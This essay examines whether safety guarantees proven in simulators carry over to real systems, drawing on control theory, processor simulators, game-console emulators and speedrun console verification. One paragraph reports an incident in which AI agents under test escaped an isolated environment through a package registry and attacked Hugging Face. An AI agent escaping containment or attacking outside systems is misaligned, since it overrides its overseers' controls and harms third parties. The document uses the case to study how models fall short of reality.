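# Whether safety guarantees proven in a simulator survive errors in the simulator

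## What a guarantee proven in a simulator does and does not say

A simulator is a program that imitates a real system by repeatedly computing its next state from its current state and an input. Engineers use simulators to design and check robots, vehicles and computer chips before they build or release them. Much safety work is done in simulators for lack of an alternative. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that autonomous machines are often too complex for formal proof, and that testing an unfinished one in the real world can be too dangerous.

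A guarantee proven in a simulator applies to the simulator. Whether it also holds for the real machine depends on how the two differ.

### The terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. The *real system* is the console, robot, vehicle or network on which the policy will run. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) write the real system as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$ and the simulator as $\hat{x}_{k+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{x}_k, \hat{u}_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input that the policy supplies, and $k$ counts the steps. *Model error* is any difference between $\hat{f}$ and $f$.

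A *safety property* is a statement that some bad thing never happens. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the standard definition from the verification literature, which requires that if the bad thing does happen, it happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The car never touches the obstacle" is a safety property, but "the car eventually arrives" is not, because no finite stretch of driving refutes it. A car that never leaves the garage therefore counts as safe in this sense, even though it never arrives.

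The *horizon* is the number of steps over which a guarantee is meant to hold. It matters most when the guarantee is a probability. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing at each step will crash in about 63% of thousand-step runs.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and passed tests

People use the word "safe" for three quite different results.

The strongest guarantee is a proof over all states, which covers every run of the simulator, including runs that nobody has tried. Such a proof usually rests on an *invariant*, which Kang and Kim describe as a property that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that no forbidden state has. Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so a checker can confirm it without following any run. Induction on the number of steps then extends the result to every run. In a large example, *Extending concurrent separation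 logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves that xv6, a small operating system kernel, keeps its invariants in every execution of a modelled computer with eight processor cores, whatever the order of interrupts, device activity and power failures.

A statistical bound covers most runs. Akella and colleagues run their simulator $N$ times from randomly drawn conditions, score each run so that a safe one gets zero or more, and keep the lowest score. If that score is zero or more, another run drawn in the same way will be safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The confidence in that statement, meaning the chance that the sample was not misleading, is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$. After 299 safe runs, for instance, one can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe. The bound applies only to runs drawn in the same way. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning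 with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about simulation-based testing in general, that its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the ones the robot will meet.

A list of passed tests supports less than either. Each test checks one input for a fixed number of steps. If an engineer picked the tests by hand, we can't infer a probability from them, however many there are. Kang and Kim acknowledge that a complete list would amount to a proof, since a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, but real machines have billions of bits, so in practice nobody completes the list.

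### The argument that carries a guarantee over

None of these results mentions the real system. To reach it, an engineer needs an argument with three premises:

1. The policy is safe in the simulator.
2. The simulator stands in a stated relation to the real system.
3. That relation preserves the safety property: if it holds, safety in the simulator implies safety on the real system.

It follows that the policy is safe on the real system. The premises are independent, and it helps to name them: the proof, the relation and the preservation. (With a statistical bound or a list of tests in place of the proof, the argument has the same shape and a weaker conclusion.)

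An error in the simulator does not invalidate the proof. As Holtman (2020) writes in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, "any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only". The error instead undermines the relation between the simulator and the real system, or the preservation of the guarantee across that relation. Kang and Kim apply this to an incident of July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents got out through the package registry, a server from which programs fetch software. OpenAI's tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make the deployed registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim observe that if OpenAI had had a safety proof for the system it thought it had, the proof would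 have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

That proof is hypothetical, but *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) reports a similar test with an actual controller. A synthesis tool used the textbook equations of a pendulum to build a controller that would keep the pendulum's angle between 0 and 0.2. The controller worked on those equations, but it let the pendulum leave the range in PyBullet, a more detailed physics simulator. PyBullet is also only a model, so the experiment shows a guarantee failing between two simulators, but there is no reason to expect the guarantee to hold up better on hardware.

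The proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy. Kang and Kim report that recent releases of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed bugs that had allowed it to accept false proofs. A second, independent checker can catch such failures.

The simulator and the real system rarely have the same kind of state, so we must define how their states, commands and time steps correspond before we can ask whether the two agree. Akella and colleagues, for example, model a four-legged robot as a unicycle. They need one map that reduces the robot's full state to the few quantities in the unicycle model, and another that turns a unicycle command into commands for the robot. The robot's control loop runs at 1,000 steps a second and the model at 10, so one step of the model corresponds to a hundred of the robot's.

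Relations between a simulator and reality also differ in strength. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for a world model that, where feasible, over-approximates reality, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Others ask only that the model and the real system stay within a measured distance of each other. A relation can be true but too weak to carry a particular guarantee over to the real system. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes robots that place objects as accurately on hardware as in simulation while violating their force limits. For these robots, it is true that they succeed equally often in both settings, but that relation does not preserve a guarantee about force.

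Choosing carefully what to prove can make the relation between simulator and reality easier to defend. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot with a *shield*, a component that overrides dangerous actions, verified over a bounded range of distance-sensor readings. On a physical robot, the navigation policy reached its goal less often than in simulation. The shield's guarantee still applied as long as the safety sensors were properly calibrated, which an engineer can check, and it did not require the simulated rooms to resemble the real ones. The test involved one robot in one building, so it is weak evidence about robots in general.

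### Where the weak premise lies now

In 2026 AI made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 software libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code of the Signal messaging protocol. All of it depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description that the reader has to trust.

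Trusted descriptions contain mistakes too. During the xv6 work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal description of RISC-V processors that the standard's governing body had adopted. Descriptions that AI writes for a particular program are much worse. *SysMoBench*, a benchmark summarised in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), cuts recorded runs of real software into short windows and checks whether the model, given the state before an action, produces the state after it. Leading AI systems scored near 100% on writing valid models and about 46% on this comparison. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from the same benchmark in which Claude was asked to model a particular database's method for keeping its copies in agreement. Claude returned more or less the version in the original research paper, and this model passed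 every check even though it bore little relation to the database.

Careful projects therefore publish the conditions under which their relation holds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program, assuming one specific processor and no interference from outside the process. Leip also quotes Anthropic and its partner Theorem as saying that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM chips, whereas their proofs concern RISC-V. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), those proofs also cover inputs only up to 64 MB. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the verified kernel project seL4, defends such lists on the grounds that checking a few explicit assumptions is far less work than checking thousands of lines of code.

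### Six ways for a simulator to be wrong

Model errors come in several classes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- *Wrong parameters.* The equations are right and a number in them is wrong. The simulated brakes slow a car at 8 m/s², the real ones at 6 m/s².
- *Missing state.* The simulator leaves out something that the real system carries from one step to the next. Processors keep recent address translations in a small store, the TLB. In a model without one, software that forgets to clear an outdated entry looks safe. The FAQ of seL4 names TLB handling among the places where faults may remain despite the proof.
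- *Wrong timing.* The right thing happens at the wrong moment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns of safety interventions that come too late on real hardware.
- *Missing randomness.* A simulated wheel always grips, and a real one sometimes slips. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore compares a textbook model, which always gives the same next state, with a simulator whose next state is partly random. The resulting guarantee is a probability.
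- *Wrong starting state.* The xv6 theorem holds for a machine that boots with a particular kernel image in memory and whose disk at first held a particular set of files. A machine that starts with other contents falls outside it.
- *Missing connections to the outside.* Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor. The seL4 proof assumes that they do not, and on the project's mailing list a reply from seL4 tells users that they must validate this for their own system. The package registry of July 2026 belongs here as well.

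The classes overlap a little. A missing delay is also missing state, since a simulator that models the delay has to store the fact that the driver has already pressed the pedal.

### A car, an obstacle and two errors

A car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 8 m away, and its policy is to brake fully from the start. At speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$, a car needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. In the simulator, $a = 8$ m/s², so the car stops in 100/16 = 6.25 m, which is 1.75 m before the obstacle.

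This can be proven as well as observed in a single run. Let $d$ be the distance left to the obstacle, and take $v^2 \le 16d$ as the invariant. It holds at the start, where $v^2 = 100$ and $16d = 128$. Each metre of braking reduces both sides by 16, so braking preserves the invariant. A collision would require $d = 0$ and $v > 0$, which the invariant rules out. The proof covers every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the inequality.

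Suppose the real brakes give only 6 m/s². The car needs 100/12 = 8.33 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. This is a *false-safe result*, a case that was safe in the simulator but unsafe on the real system. The proof contains no errors, but on the real car each metre of braking takes only 12 off the left side and still takes 16 off the right. The initial slack of 28 therefore shrinks by 4 per metre and is gone after 7 m, one metre before the impact.

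Which premise failed depends on the relation the engineer stated. If it was "the real stopping distance is within 1 m of the simulated one", the relation is false, because the two distances differ by 2.08 m. If it was "within 2.5 m", the relation is true but does not preserve safety, because the car had only 1.75 m to spare.

If the brakes are back at 8 m/s² but respond 0.165 s late, the car travels 1.65 m before it starts to slow and stops after 7.90 m. The margin shrinks from 1.75 m to 0.10 m, and another hundredth of a second of delay would use it up. The car is still safe, but the proof no longer shows this because it assumed that braking begins at once.

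| Real braking | Delay | Distance to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | none | 6.25 m | stops 1.75 m short |
| 6 m/s² | none | 8.33 m | hits at 2 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.165 s | 7.90 m | stops 0.10 m short |
| 7.5 m/s² | none | 6.67 m | stops 1.33 m short |
| 7.5 m/s² | 0.165 s | 8.32 m | hits at about 2.2 m/s |

The last two rows add a milder brake error, with brakes of 7.5 m/s². Neither this error nor the delay causes a crash alone, but together they do, so testing the two errors one at a time would miss the crash.

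## How accurate an emulator can be, and how anyone knows

An *emulator* is a simulator of a digital machine that runs the machine's original software. Emulators of old game consoles are close to the best case for matching a simulator to a real system. A console has a finite number of states and moves between them on clock ticks, so nobody has to estimate friction or weather. Anyone who owns a console can run the same program on both it and the emulator and compare the results. Hobbyists have done this since the 1990s, but much of the match is still taken on trust.

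### How finely an emulator divides time

The chips in a console all work at once, but an emulator usually takes turns, running one chip for a while and then the others until they catch up. Its accuracy depends largely on how long each turn lasts. Near's *Cooperative Threading* (2019) describes the options for the Super Nintendo (SNES), an early-1990s console. Near, who earlier used the name byuu, wrote the SNES emulators bsnes and higan.

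In an *instruction-level* emulator, a turn is one whole instruction of the main processor. Near says this was about the standard in the late 1990s.

A *cycle-level* or *cycle-accurate* emulator splits each instruction into clock cycles. To load a byte from a table, for example, the SNES processor fetches the instruction code, then the two halves of the table's address, sometimes idles for a cycle, and then reads the byte. The emulator runs the other chips after each step.

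Some emulators simulate steps even shorter than a processor cycle, which on the SNES lasts 6 to 12 ticks of a master clock. During those ticks, the processor puts an address on the *bus*, the wires that the chips share, and the chip at that address takes some time to respond.

The developer of mGBA, an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, distinguishes cycle accuracy from *cycle-count accuracy*. In a cycle-count accurate emulator, every instruction takes the right number of cycles but runs as an indivisible block, so events inside the instruction can happen in the wrong order.

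The order in which a console's circuits use their shared bus decides whether a player can finish the SNES game *Speedy Gonzales*. For years, every emulator froze at a switch that the player must hit in level 6-1. Near's *State of Emulation III* (2010) traces the freeze to a bug in the game, which keeps reading from an address where no chip responds until it gets a particular value. On such a read, the processor picks up whatever byte last crossed the bus. Normally this is the last byte of the reading instruction, so the value never changes and the loop never ends. On the console, however, another circuit uses the same bus to copy data to the video chips. Sooner or later, one of its transfers falls between the processor's fetch of the instruction and the read, leaving a different byte on the bus, and the game continues. An emulator that runs the whole instruction in one step cannot let a transfer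 happen partway through.

According to mGBA's developer, newer machines have fewer such cases because their designers built in protections, but they still have some. For example, a single instruction on the Nintendo DS can send several commands to the graphics chip's queue. If the queue fills up partway, the real processor stops in the middle of the instruction, which a cycle-count accurate emulator can't do.

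The size of a timing error is a poor guide to its effect. Near wrote in *Accuracy takes power* (Ars Technica, 2011) that most software appears to work normally even when the timing is off by as much as 20%. However, the *Speedy Gonzales* freeze depends on the position of a single transfer.

### What each step costs

In the 1990s, a 25 MHz or so PC was enough to run NESticle, an emulator of the older Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). Among more faithful NES emulators, Nestopia needed 800 MHz and Nintendulator needed 1.6 GHz, while bsnes needed 2 to 3 GHz. Near's rule of thumb was that an emulator twice as accurate runs about half as fast.

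Individual improvements often slow an emulator less than the rule suggests. When bsnes began to draw the picture pixel by pixel instead of line by line, it became about 40% slower, though Near had expected a 200–300% slowdown. Near's *State of Emulation V* (2019) describes a similar surprise with the SA-1, an extra processor in some game cartridges that competes with the main one for memory. Near had thought PCs were too slow to emulate the resulting delays, but the emulated timings came within about 1% of the real ones, and emulating them reduced speed by about 20%.

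Good engineering can also reduce the computing power that accuracy requires. To keep the SNES's main processor and audio chip in step at every tick, an emulator has to switch between them millions of times a second. But the two chips share only four addresses, so bsnes lets the main processor run ahead and makes the audio chip catch up only when the processor reads one of them. This cuts the switches to a few thousand a second with no loss of accuracy. mGBA's developer attributes much of higan's notorious slowness to Near's preference for readable code over fast code.

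### What stayed guesswork

More computing power doesn't make an emulator more accurate when nobody knows what the hardware does. Near's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) explains why people have worked out how some of the SNES's chips behave but not others.

Near worked out the main processor's timing with test programs that ran chosen code at an exact cycle and checked the result, which worked because software on the console can read the processor's registers and memory. The audio generator also writes its output to memory, so another developer, blargg, could study it in the same way. The two video chips send their pixels straight to the television, and no program on the console can read them.

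These chips have 52 registers that a program can write to and 12 that it can read. They also have an unknown number of internal *latches*, which store a copy of a register's value while the chip draws a line. Developers learn about latches mostly from games that display incorrectly. For instance, *Full Throttle Racing* changes a scrolling register at around cycles 40 to 80 of a line. The picture is correct only if the chip has already copied part of the old value, so the copying must happen before cycle 40, but the exact cycle is a guess. If the guess is too early, some other game may break, and Near would have had to retest more than 3,500 titles to rule that out.

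The guesses also depend on one another. Near compares the problem to the equation 2x + y = 120, which has many solutions, except that the video chips have hundreds of unknowns. An emulator can therefore show the right picture even when some of the guesses are wrong, and testing more games may not reveal the errors.

Near saw better ways to settle the matter. One was to build a custom circuit board so that a PC could run millions of automatic tests on the two chips and record the signals at their pins. Another was to trace every transistor from photographs of the opened chips. Photographs at 20 times magnification already existed, but tracing required at least 50 times.

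### Compatibility and accuracy

NESdev Wiki's *Accuracy*, a page by NES programmers, distinguishes compatibility from accuracy, which people often confuse. *Compatibility* is how well an emulator reproduces the console's output for a particular known program. *Accuracy* is how well it does so for an arbitrary, unknown one. NESticle was highly compatible, since it ran a wide selection of popular games, but it was not very accurate. A guarantee about a new policy requires accuracy, because the policy may produce inputs that nobody has tried.

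An emulator's compatibility can be much higher than its accuracy. Writing as byuu in *bsnes* (2006), a development blog, Near judged that the sound worked fine in 99% of games although the emulated sound chip was only about 80% accurate. Developers can also raise compatibility without improving accuracy. Near describes how early SNES emulators came to run more games through fixes that nobody had checked against a console. Each fix made one game work but tended to break others.

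An error can also go unnoticed because nobody knows what the right output looks like. In the SNES game *Air Strike Patrol*, the player's aircraft casts a shadow that shows where its bombs will land. The game draws the shadow by changing the screen's brightness partway through a line. Emulators that drew whole lines at once left it out, and the game still seemed to play perfectly.

NESdev Wiki says that nobody can measure an emulator's accuracy directly, because doing so amounts to solving a version of the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. This is solvable in principle for a machine with limited memory, since one can follow the machine until it either stops or repeats an earlier state. In practice, neither this method nor a complete list of tests is feasible, since even the NES's 2 KB of working memory can hold $2^{16384}$ different contents.

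The wiki suggests that it would be easier to prove an emulator equivalent to the *netlists* of the NES's processor and video chip, which list each chip's components and the connections between them. Such a proof would not require running any programs. Like a proof by invariant, it would only have to show that if the emulator and the netlist start a clock tick in matching states, they also end it in matching states. Emulator authors now use tests to support the claim that their emulators match the hardware. The proof would make that claim a theorem, at least as far as the netlist describes the chip.

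### Permissive and strict errors

For safety, the direction of an error matters more than its size. An emulator is *permissive* when it runs a program that would fail on the console, and *strict* when it fails on a program the console would run.

Emulators often accept operations that the real hardware does not. The NES accepts writes to its video memory only while it is not drawing the picture, but the emulator NESticle accepted them at any time. The NES also ignores most writes to its video registers during the first frame after a reset, and most emulators do not. As a result, NESdev Wiki reports, early hobbyists who developed on emulators wrote programs that the NES could not run.

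The same thing happened on the SNES. Near names four fan translations whose text was invisible on a real console because they wrote to video memory while the video chip had locked it. Programmers had known about this lock since 1997, and emulating it took one line of code, but the most popular emulator still left it out in 2011. Near's *State of Emulation I* (2014) describes one of Near's own modified games, which was visibly corrupt on a real SNES. ZSNES, the leading emulator, ran 99% of commercial games.

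Running every commercial game on an emulator will reveal many of its strict errors but few of its permissive errors. Publishers had to test their games on real consoles, so the released versions rarely do anything that fails on a console.

The general rule is that a permissive simulator produces false-safe results and a strict one produces false alarms. Let $F_{\text{real}}$ be the set of programs that fail on the real system and $F_{\text{sim}}$ the set that fail in the simulator. A guarantee carries over if $F_{\text{real}} \subseteq F_{\text{sim}}$, meaning that everything that fails on the real system also fails in the simulator. The simulator can fail on other programs too. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy, and engineers can sometimes meet it on purpose by making the simulator fail wherever they are unsure. (An over-approximation is strict in this sense, because the extra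 behaviours can only make more programs fail.)

The same error can be permissive for one program and strict for another. The emulated processor in ZSNES ran more than 40% too fast. A program that must finish before the next frame could therefore meet that deadline in ZSNES but miss it on the console, a false-safe result. A program that counts instructions to time its wait for another chip could stop waiting too early in ZSNES but work on the console, a false alarm.

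Users tend to push emulators to be more permissive. As Near pointed out, few people want a more accurate emulator if their favourite translations stop working on it. By 2019 Near had come to support old hobbyist programs that never ran on a real console, and had split the work between bsnes, for convenience and speed, and higan, for accuracy.

### Hardware test suites

Many emulator errors don't show up in commercial games, so developers write test programs solely to expose differences between an emulator and the real console. NESdev Wiki lists dozens for the NES, some of which check the video chip's timing to a single clock tick.

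100thCoin's *AccuracyCoin* collects 136 such tests in one program and reports a pass or a numbered error for each. One checks for an extra read that the NES processor makes. When the processor adds an offset to an address, it adds the lower half first. If the sum carries into the upper half, the processor reads from the uncorrected address before the correct one. The test reads from address 20F2 plus an offset of 10 (both hexadecimal), so the processor reads address 2002 and then 2102. Both addresses lead to the video chip's status register. Reading that register clears one of its flags, so the extra read changes the value the program receives. The test has eleven error codes, some for cases where the extra read should not happen.

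Good emulators now pass nearly all the tests. Alyosha, an emulator author on TASVideos, a site for computer-assisted game runs, reported passing 128 of the 131 tests then in the suite. The three failures involved recent discoveries about the video chip. Alyosha had also hoped the work would fix some recorded runs that still went wrong. In a forum thread about *AccuracyCoin*, one commenter said that only a handful of emulators beat the NES Classic, Nintendo's own re-release of the console. The commenter gave no figures, but the remark suggests that high scores are not yet typical.

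An emulator with a full score would show none of the differences the suite tests for, and the suite grows as people discover more.

The suite's history also shows that consoles of the same model differ from one another. 100thCoin removed one test after several real video chips of the same revision failed it, and another after many consoles were found to start with random values in their processor registers. Some of the remaining tests accept more than one answer, depending on when and where Nintendo made the console. The colour memory starts with different contents on every console tested. Another test checks that a value left on the video chip's data bus fades within a second. The fading looks like leaking electric charge, which a netlist of ideal switches would leave out.

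Even the way a test is loaded onto the console can affect the result. Hobbyists usually load test programs from a flash cartridge, which is a reprogrammable game cartridge. In the TASVideos thread *SNES Accuracy Test?*, the emulator author Nach explains that one such cartridge makes a real NES fail some accuracy tests because the cartridge runs its own code before the test and changes the console's starting state.

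### Measured errors in processor simulators

Computer architects have measured simulator error more systematically. They use simulators to predict how fast a new processor design will run programs, and they can check a simulator of an existing processor against the chip.

Desikan, Burger and Keckler (2001), in *Measuring Experimental Error in Microprocessor Simulation*, built a simulator of the Alpha 21264 processor and compared it with a Compaq workstation that contained one. They began with 21 tiny programs, each exercising one part of the chip. At first the simulated number of cycles per instruction was off by 74.7% on average. They then tracked down the causes, which included a circuit for computing jump addresses early that the manufacturer's documentation did not mention. The average error fell to 2%.

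They then ran ten full-sized programs from SPEC2000, a standard benchmark, and the average error was 18%. These programs relied heavily on main memory, for which documentation was scarce, while the tiny programs had mostly used just the processor and its fast local memory. A simulator can therefore be accurate on small tests and still be far off on whole programs.

Desikan and colleagues ran the same ten programs on two simulators that nobody had validated:

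| Simulator | Average error | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Validated Alpha simulator | 18% | too slow on nine programs of ten |
| The same, without ten detailed features | 40% | too slow on nine programs of ten |
| SimpleScalar's standard simulator | 37% | too fast on all ten |

Researchers had used SimpleScalar for hundreds of publications. Its error is dangerous for a guarantee about deadlines because the simulator underestimates how long tasks take. A task that took 10 milliseconds in a simulator with that error would take about 16 on the workstation.

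Averages can also hide errors. Over the ten programs, the validated simulator and the workstation both averaged 1.05 instructions per cycle, but the simulator was off by as much as 43% on individual programs. Desikan and colleagues call the matching averages a coincidence.

Weaver and McKee (2008), in *Are Cycle Accurate Simulations a Waste of Time?*, set up SESC, a cycle-accurate simulator, to match a MIPS R12000 machine as closely as they could. Its cycles per instruction differed from the hardware's by 22.6% on integer programs and 46.4% on floating-point ones. "Cycle-accurate" means that a simulator assigns events to individual cycles, but it can still assign them to the wrong cycles.

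Architects often reply that a simulator only needs to rank designs correctly, even if its absolute numbers are wrong. Gibson, Kunz and colleagues, who compared simulators with a multiprocessor built at Stanford, note that people usually assume without proof that a simulator can do this. Desikan and colleagues found a case where the assumption appears to fail. An earlier study had simulated a processor with fewer shortcuts for passing results between instructions and a slower register file, the small store that holds the values in use. The simulated processor slowed so much that the researchers designed new kinds of register file. When Desikan and colleagues repeated the experiment on their validated simulator, the slowdown disappeared.

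## Why inputs that work in an emulator fail on a real console

A *tool-assisted speedrun*, or TAS, is a list of controller inputs that completes a game faster than a person could. Its author usually builds it in an emulator, saving the game's state and retrying each moment until it goes well. *Console verification* means playing the finished list on a real console. According to TASVideos, its main goal is to check whether the TAS works on the original machine.

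Inputs that work in an emulator often fail on a real console. In one run of the Game Boy Color game *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*, the hero collects a key and then crosses a pit in the emulator, but on the real hardware the same inputs drop him into the pit. Alyosha started the log of failed replays that includes this case, *Console De-Verified*. A *desync* is the point in a replay at which the real machine stops doing what the emulator did with the same inputs.

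A TAS is a very simple policy that runs in *open loop*, following a fixed list of inputs whatever happens. A *closed-loop* policy instead chooses each input from the latest observation.

### From the emulator to the controller port

The emulator saves a TAS as a *movie*, usually a file with one input for each video frame, at about 60 frames a second. But the game's code may read, or *poll*, the controllers several times in a frame or, when the game falls behind, not at all. So someone plays the movie in the emulator while a script makes a *dump*, a recording of the inputs at each poll.

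A *replay device*, usually a small circuit built around a microcontroller, holds the dump and plugs into the controller port. An older TASVideos guide explains how such a device imitates an NES controller. The game pulses a "latch" line, and the controller stores the state of its eight buttons. The game then pulses a "clock" line, typically eight times, and reads one button per pulse. The replay device responds to the same pulses with the next input from the dump. It has no access to the game's state, so it keeps time by counting polls. For Game Boy games, the common method is to count cycles of the audio hardware since power-on instead.

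A replay device that counts the console's polls is immune to some timing errors. In Alyosha's thread *Console Verification R & D*, Bigbass, who builds replay devices, describes a flash cartridge that froze the game for 12 or 13 frames whenever a run pressed all eight buttons at once. The runs still worked because the console did not poll during the freeze, so the device waited.

The conversion from movie to dump, which maps the emulator's steps to the console's, can be wrong. In the Game Boy game *Avenging Spirit*, the player beat the second boss in the emulator but missed a jump on the console and got a Game Over. The run worked once the conversion shifted its starting offset by one audio sample and rounded times up instead of down. The same change fixed a run of *The Humans*, after Alyosha had traced that run's failure to the conversion script.

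### What the console holds when it switches on

When a console switches on, its working memory contains arbitrary values. An emulator usually fills the memory with a fixed pattern so that runs repeat exactly. This makes no difference to a game that clears its memory first, but some games use the leftover values to seed their random numbers.

DrD2k9, who made a tool-assisted speedrun of *Donkey Kong*, explains in the log of failures that the values in memory at startup vary between consoles and, on a single console, depend on which game ran before. The *Donkey Kong* run worked on the console only after another cartridge had filled the memory with the emulator's starting values, and anyone replaying the run has to do this each time. DrD2k9 doubts that better emulation could solve the problem, and that seems right, since the real console has no single starting state for an emulator to copy.

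Changing what the emulator assumes about starting memory is sometimes enough to make a run work on a console. Alyosha changed the emulator's starting memory from a pattern of 00 and FF bytes to all zeros, and a run of *Time Lord* then worked on his NES without any preparation. The fall into the pit in *Oracle of Seasons* also came from uninitialised memory, together with save memory that contained zeros instead of FF bytes.

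Clocks have a starting state too. The NES processor ticks once for every 12 ticks of a master clock, and the video chip once for every 4. Each chip uses a counter to divide the master clock. Bigbass explains that these counters start at effectively random values, so the two chips can start in different alignments, which they keep until the next reset. Nobody can set the alignment from outside, so the only option is to reset the console until the right one comes up. Some consoles seem to favour certain alignments.

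*Who Framed Roger Rabbit* was one of the games that depended on the console's power-on state. In Alyosha's replays, items appeared in the right places about one time in ten, and even then the enemies were in the wrong places. Alyosha ruled out random starting memory as the cause because it made no difference in the emulator. Tests of the NES at power-on eventually showed which settings reproduced the console's behavior.

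### Extra polls and discarded inputs

The NES's sound hardware can play short recordings, which it fetches from memory while the game runs. If a fetch coincides with a controller read, a design flaw causes an extra read whose result is discarded. The extra read advances the controller to the next button, so the game misses one. Most games guard against this by polling the controller until two consecutive results match, so the number of polls per frame varies.

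If a game polls the controller more than once per frame, a replay device that treats every poll as a new frame will run ahead of the game. Builders use two filters to prevent this. A *latch filter* gives the same input to all polls within about 8 milliseconds, or half a frame. A *clock filter* ignores extra pulses that arrive within about 4 microseconds of a real one. With a latch filter, a replay can succeed even if the emulator gets the number of polls wrong. However, a latch filter breaks games that read the first few buttons in one frame and the rest in the next. For those games, the dump has to list every poll separately, and the emulator must predict each one correctly.

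On the Nintendo 64 (N64), the problem comes from controller readings that the game discards. Most N64 games read the controller on every video frame, which lasts 16.66 milliseconds. If a picture takes 17 milliseconds to prepare, the console shows the previous picture again and reads the controller again. The game has already used an earlier input for the picture in progress, so it discards the new one. This repeated picture is called a *lag frame*. An emulator whose timing is off by 2% can produce a lag frame where the console has none, or omit one that the console has, and the game then discards different inputs.

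*Super Mario 64* avoids this because it polls the controller once per pass through its main loop, however long the pass takes. Runs made in an emulator with poor timing therefore still work on the console, so a successful replay is not evidence that the emulator's timing is right.

N64 emulators can also be more permissive than the console. *TASBot*, a page on the *Super Mario 64* wiki Ukikipedia, warns that a run may crash the real console even if it plays without trouble in the emulator Mupen.

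### The SNES audio clock

The SNES's main processor and video chips get their clock from a quartz crystal. Its audio processor has a separate clock based on a ceramic resonator, which is much less precise. Games sometimes have to wait for the audio processor to finish a task. If the wait ends just before a new frame on one console and just after it on another, the second console falls a frame behind and later inputs arrive at the wrong moment.

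Nintendo's documentation specifies 32,000 audio samples a second for the SNES. 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reports that emulator developers had noticed faster consoles by 2007 and now generally use 32,040 Hz. In February 2025 Alan Cecil, whose TASBot project replays tool-assisted speedruns on real consoles, asked SNES owners to measure their consoles' rates. Time Extension's *SNES Consoles Appear To Be "Getting Faster" As They Age* (2025) gives the results from the first 143 responses, and Hackaday published a wider range later that month.

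| Figure | Rate | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 32,000 Hz | early 1990s, Nintendo |
| Usual emulator setting | 32,040 Hz | based on measurements from about 2007 |
| Survey average | 32,076 Hz | March 2025, Time Extension |
| Range of warm consoles | 31,965 to 32,182 Hz | March 2025, Time Extension |
| Range of submitted figures | 31,976 to 32,349 Hz | 24 March 2025, Hackaday |

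The later range has a higher maximum, as expected with more responses, but it also has a higher minimum, which adding responses cannot cause. Either the two ranges cover different readings or someone removed some of the early ones.

Temperature has a smaller effect. Consoles sped up by 8 Hz on average as they warmed up, and in a test, one console's speed changed by 32 Hz between freezer and room temperature.

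Cecil believes that consoles speed up as they age, based on later measurements being higher than earlier ones. This is weak evidence, because nobody seems to have measured the same consoles decades apart, and it is unclear how many consoles were measured to get the figure of 32,040 Hz. A commenter in Alyosha's thread on SNES replays says such resonators can be off by up to 0.5%, or 160 Hz in either direction, even when new. Much of the variation between consoles could therefore have existed from the start. The cause hardly matters for a guarantee, since the consoles differ today.

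Some runs tolerate far less variation than this. Alyosha found that a run of *Super Metroid* had problems in the emulator when the audio rate went from 32,040 to 32,045 Hz. A typical console's audio rate changes by more than that as it warms up. Inputs this sensitive can't work on every SNES, and they may not work on the same SNES an hour later.

Some runs can include a timing margin. Amaraticando, another TAS author, suggests giving up one frame, or triggering different sounds earlier, so that the wait ends in the same frame whatever the exact audio speed. This makes the run slightly slower but lets it work on more consoles.

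Others have tried to remove the variation from the console. *Deliciously synchronizing the SNES' APU to its CPU clock* describes a modified SNES in which one master clock drives both the main processor and the audio processor. Together with other workarounds, this made *Donkey Kong Country 2* reliable, but *Super Metroid* still failed. Resetting all the chips together at a fixed point in the clock cycle then left about 20 patterns of behaviour, because a counter in the audio hardware still started at a random value. Delaying the main processor until the audio processor had settled helped further, but the console was still not fully deterministic.

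### *Batman* and the missing interrupt rule

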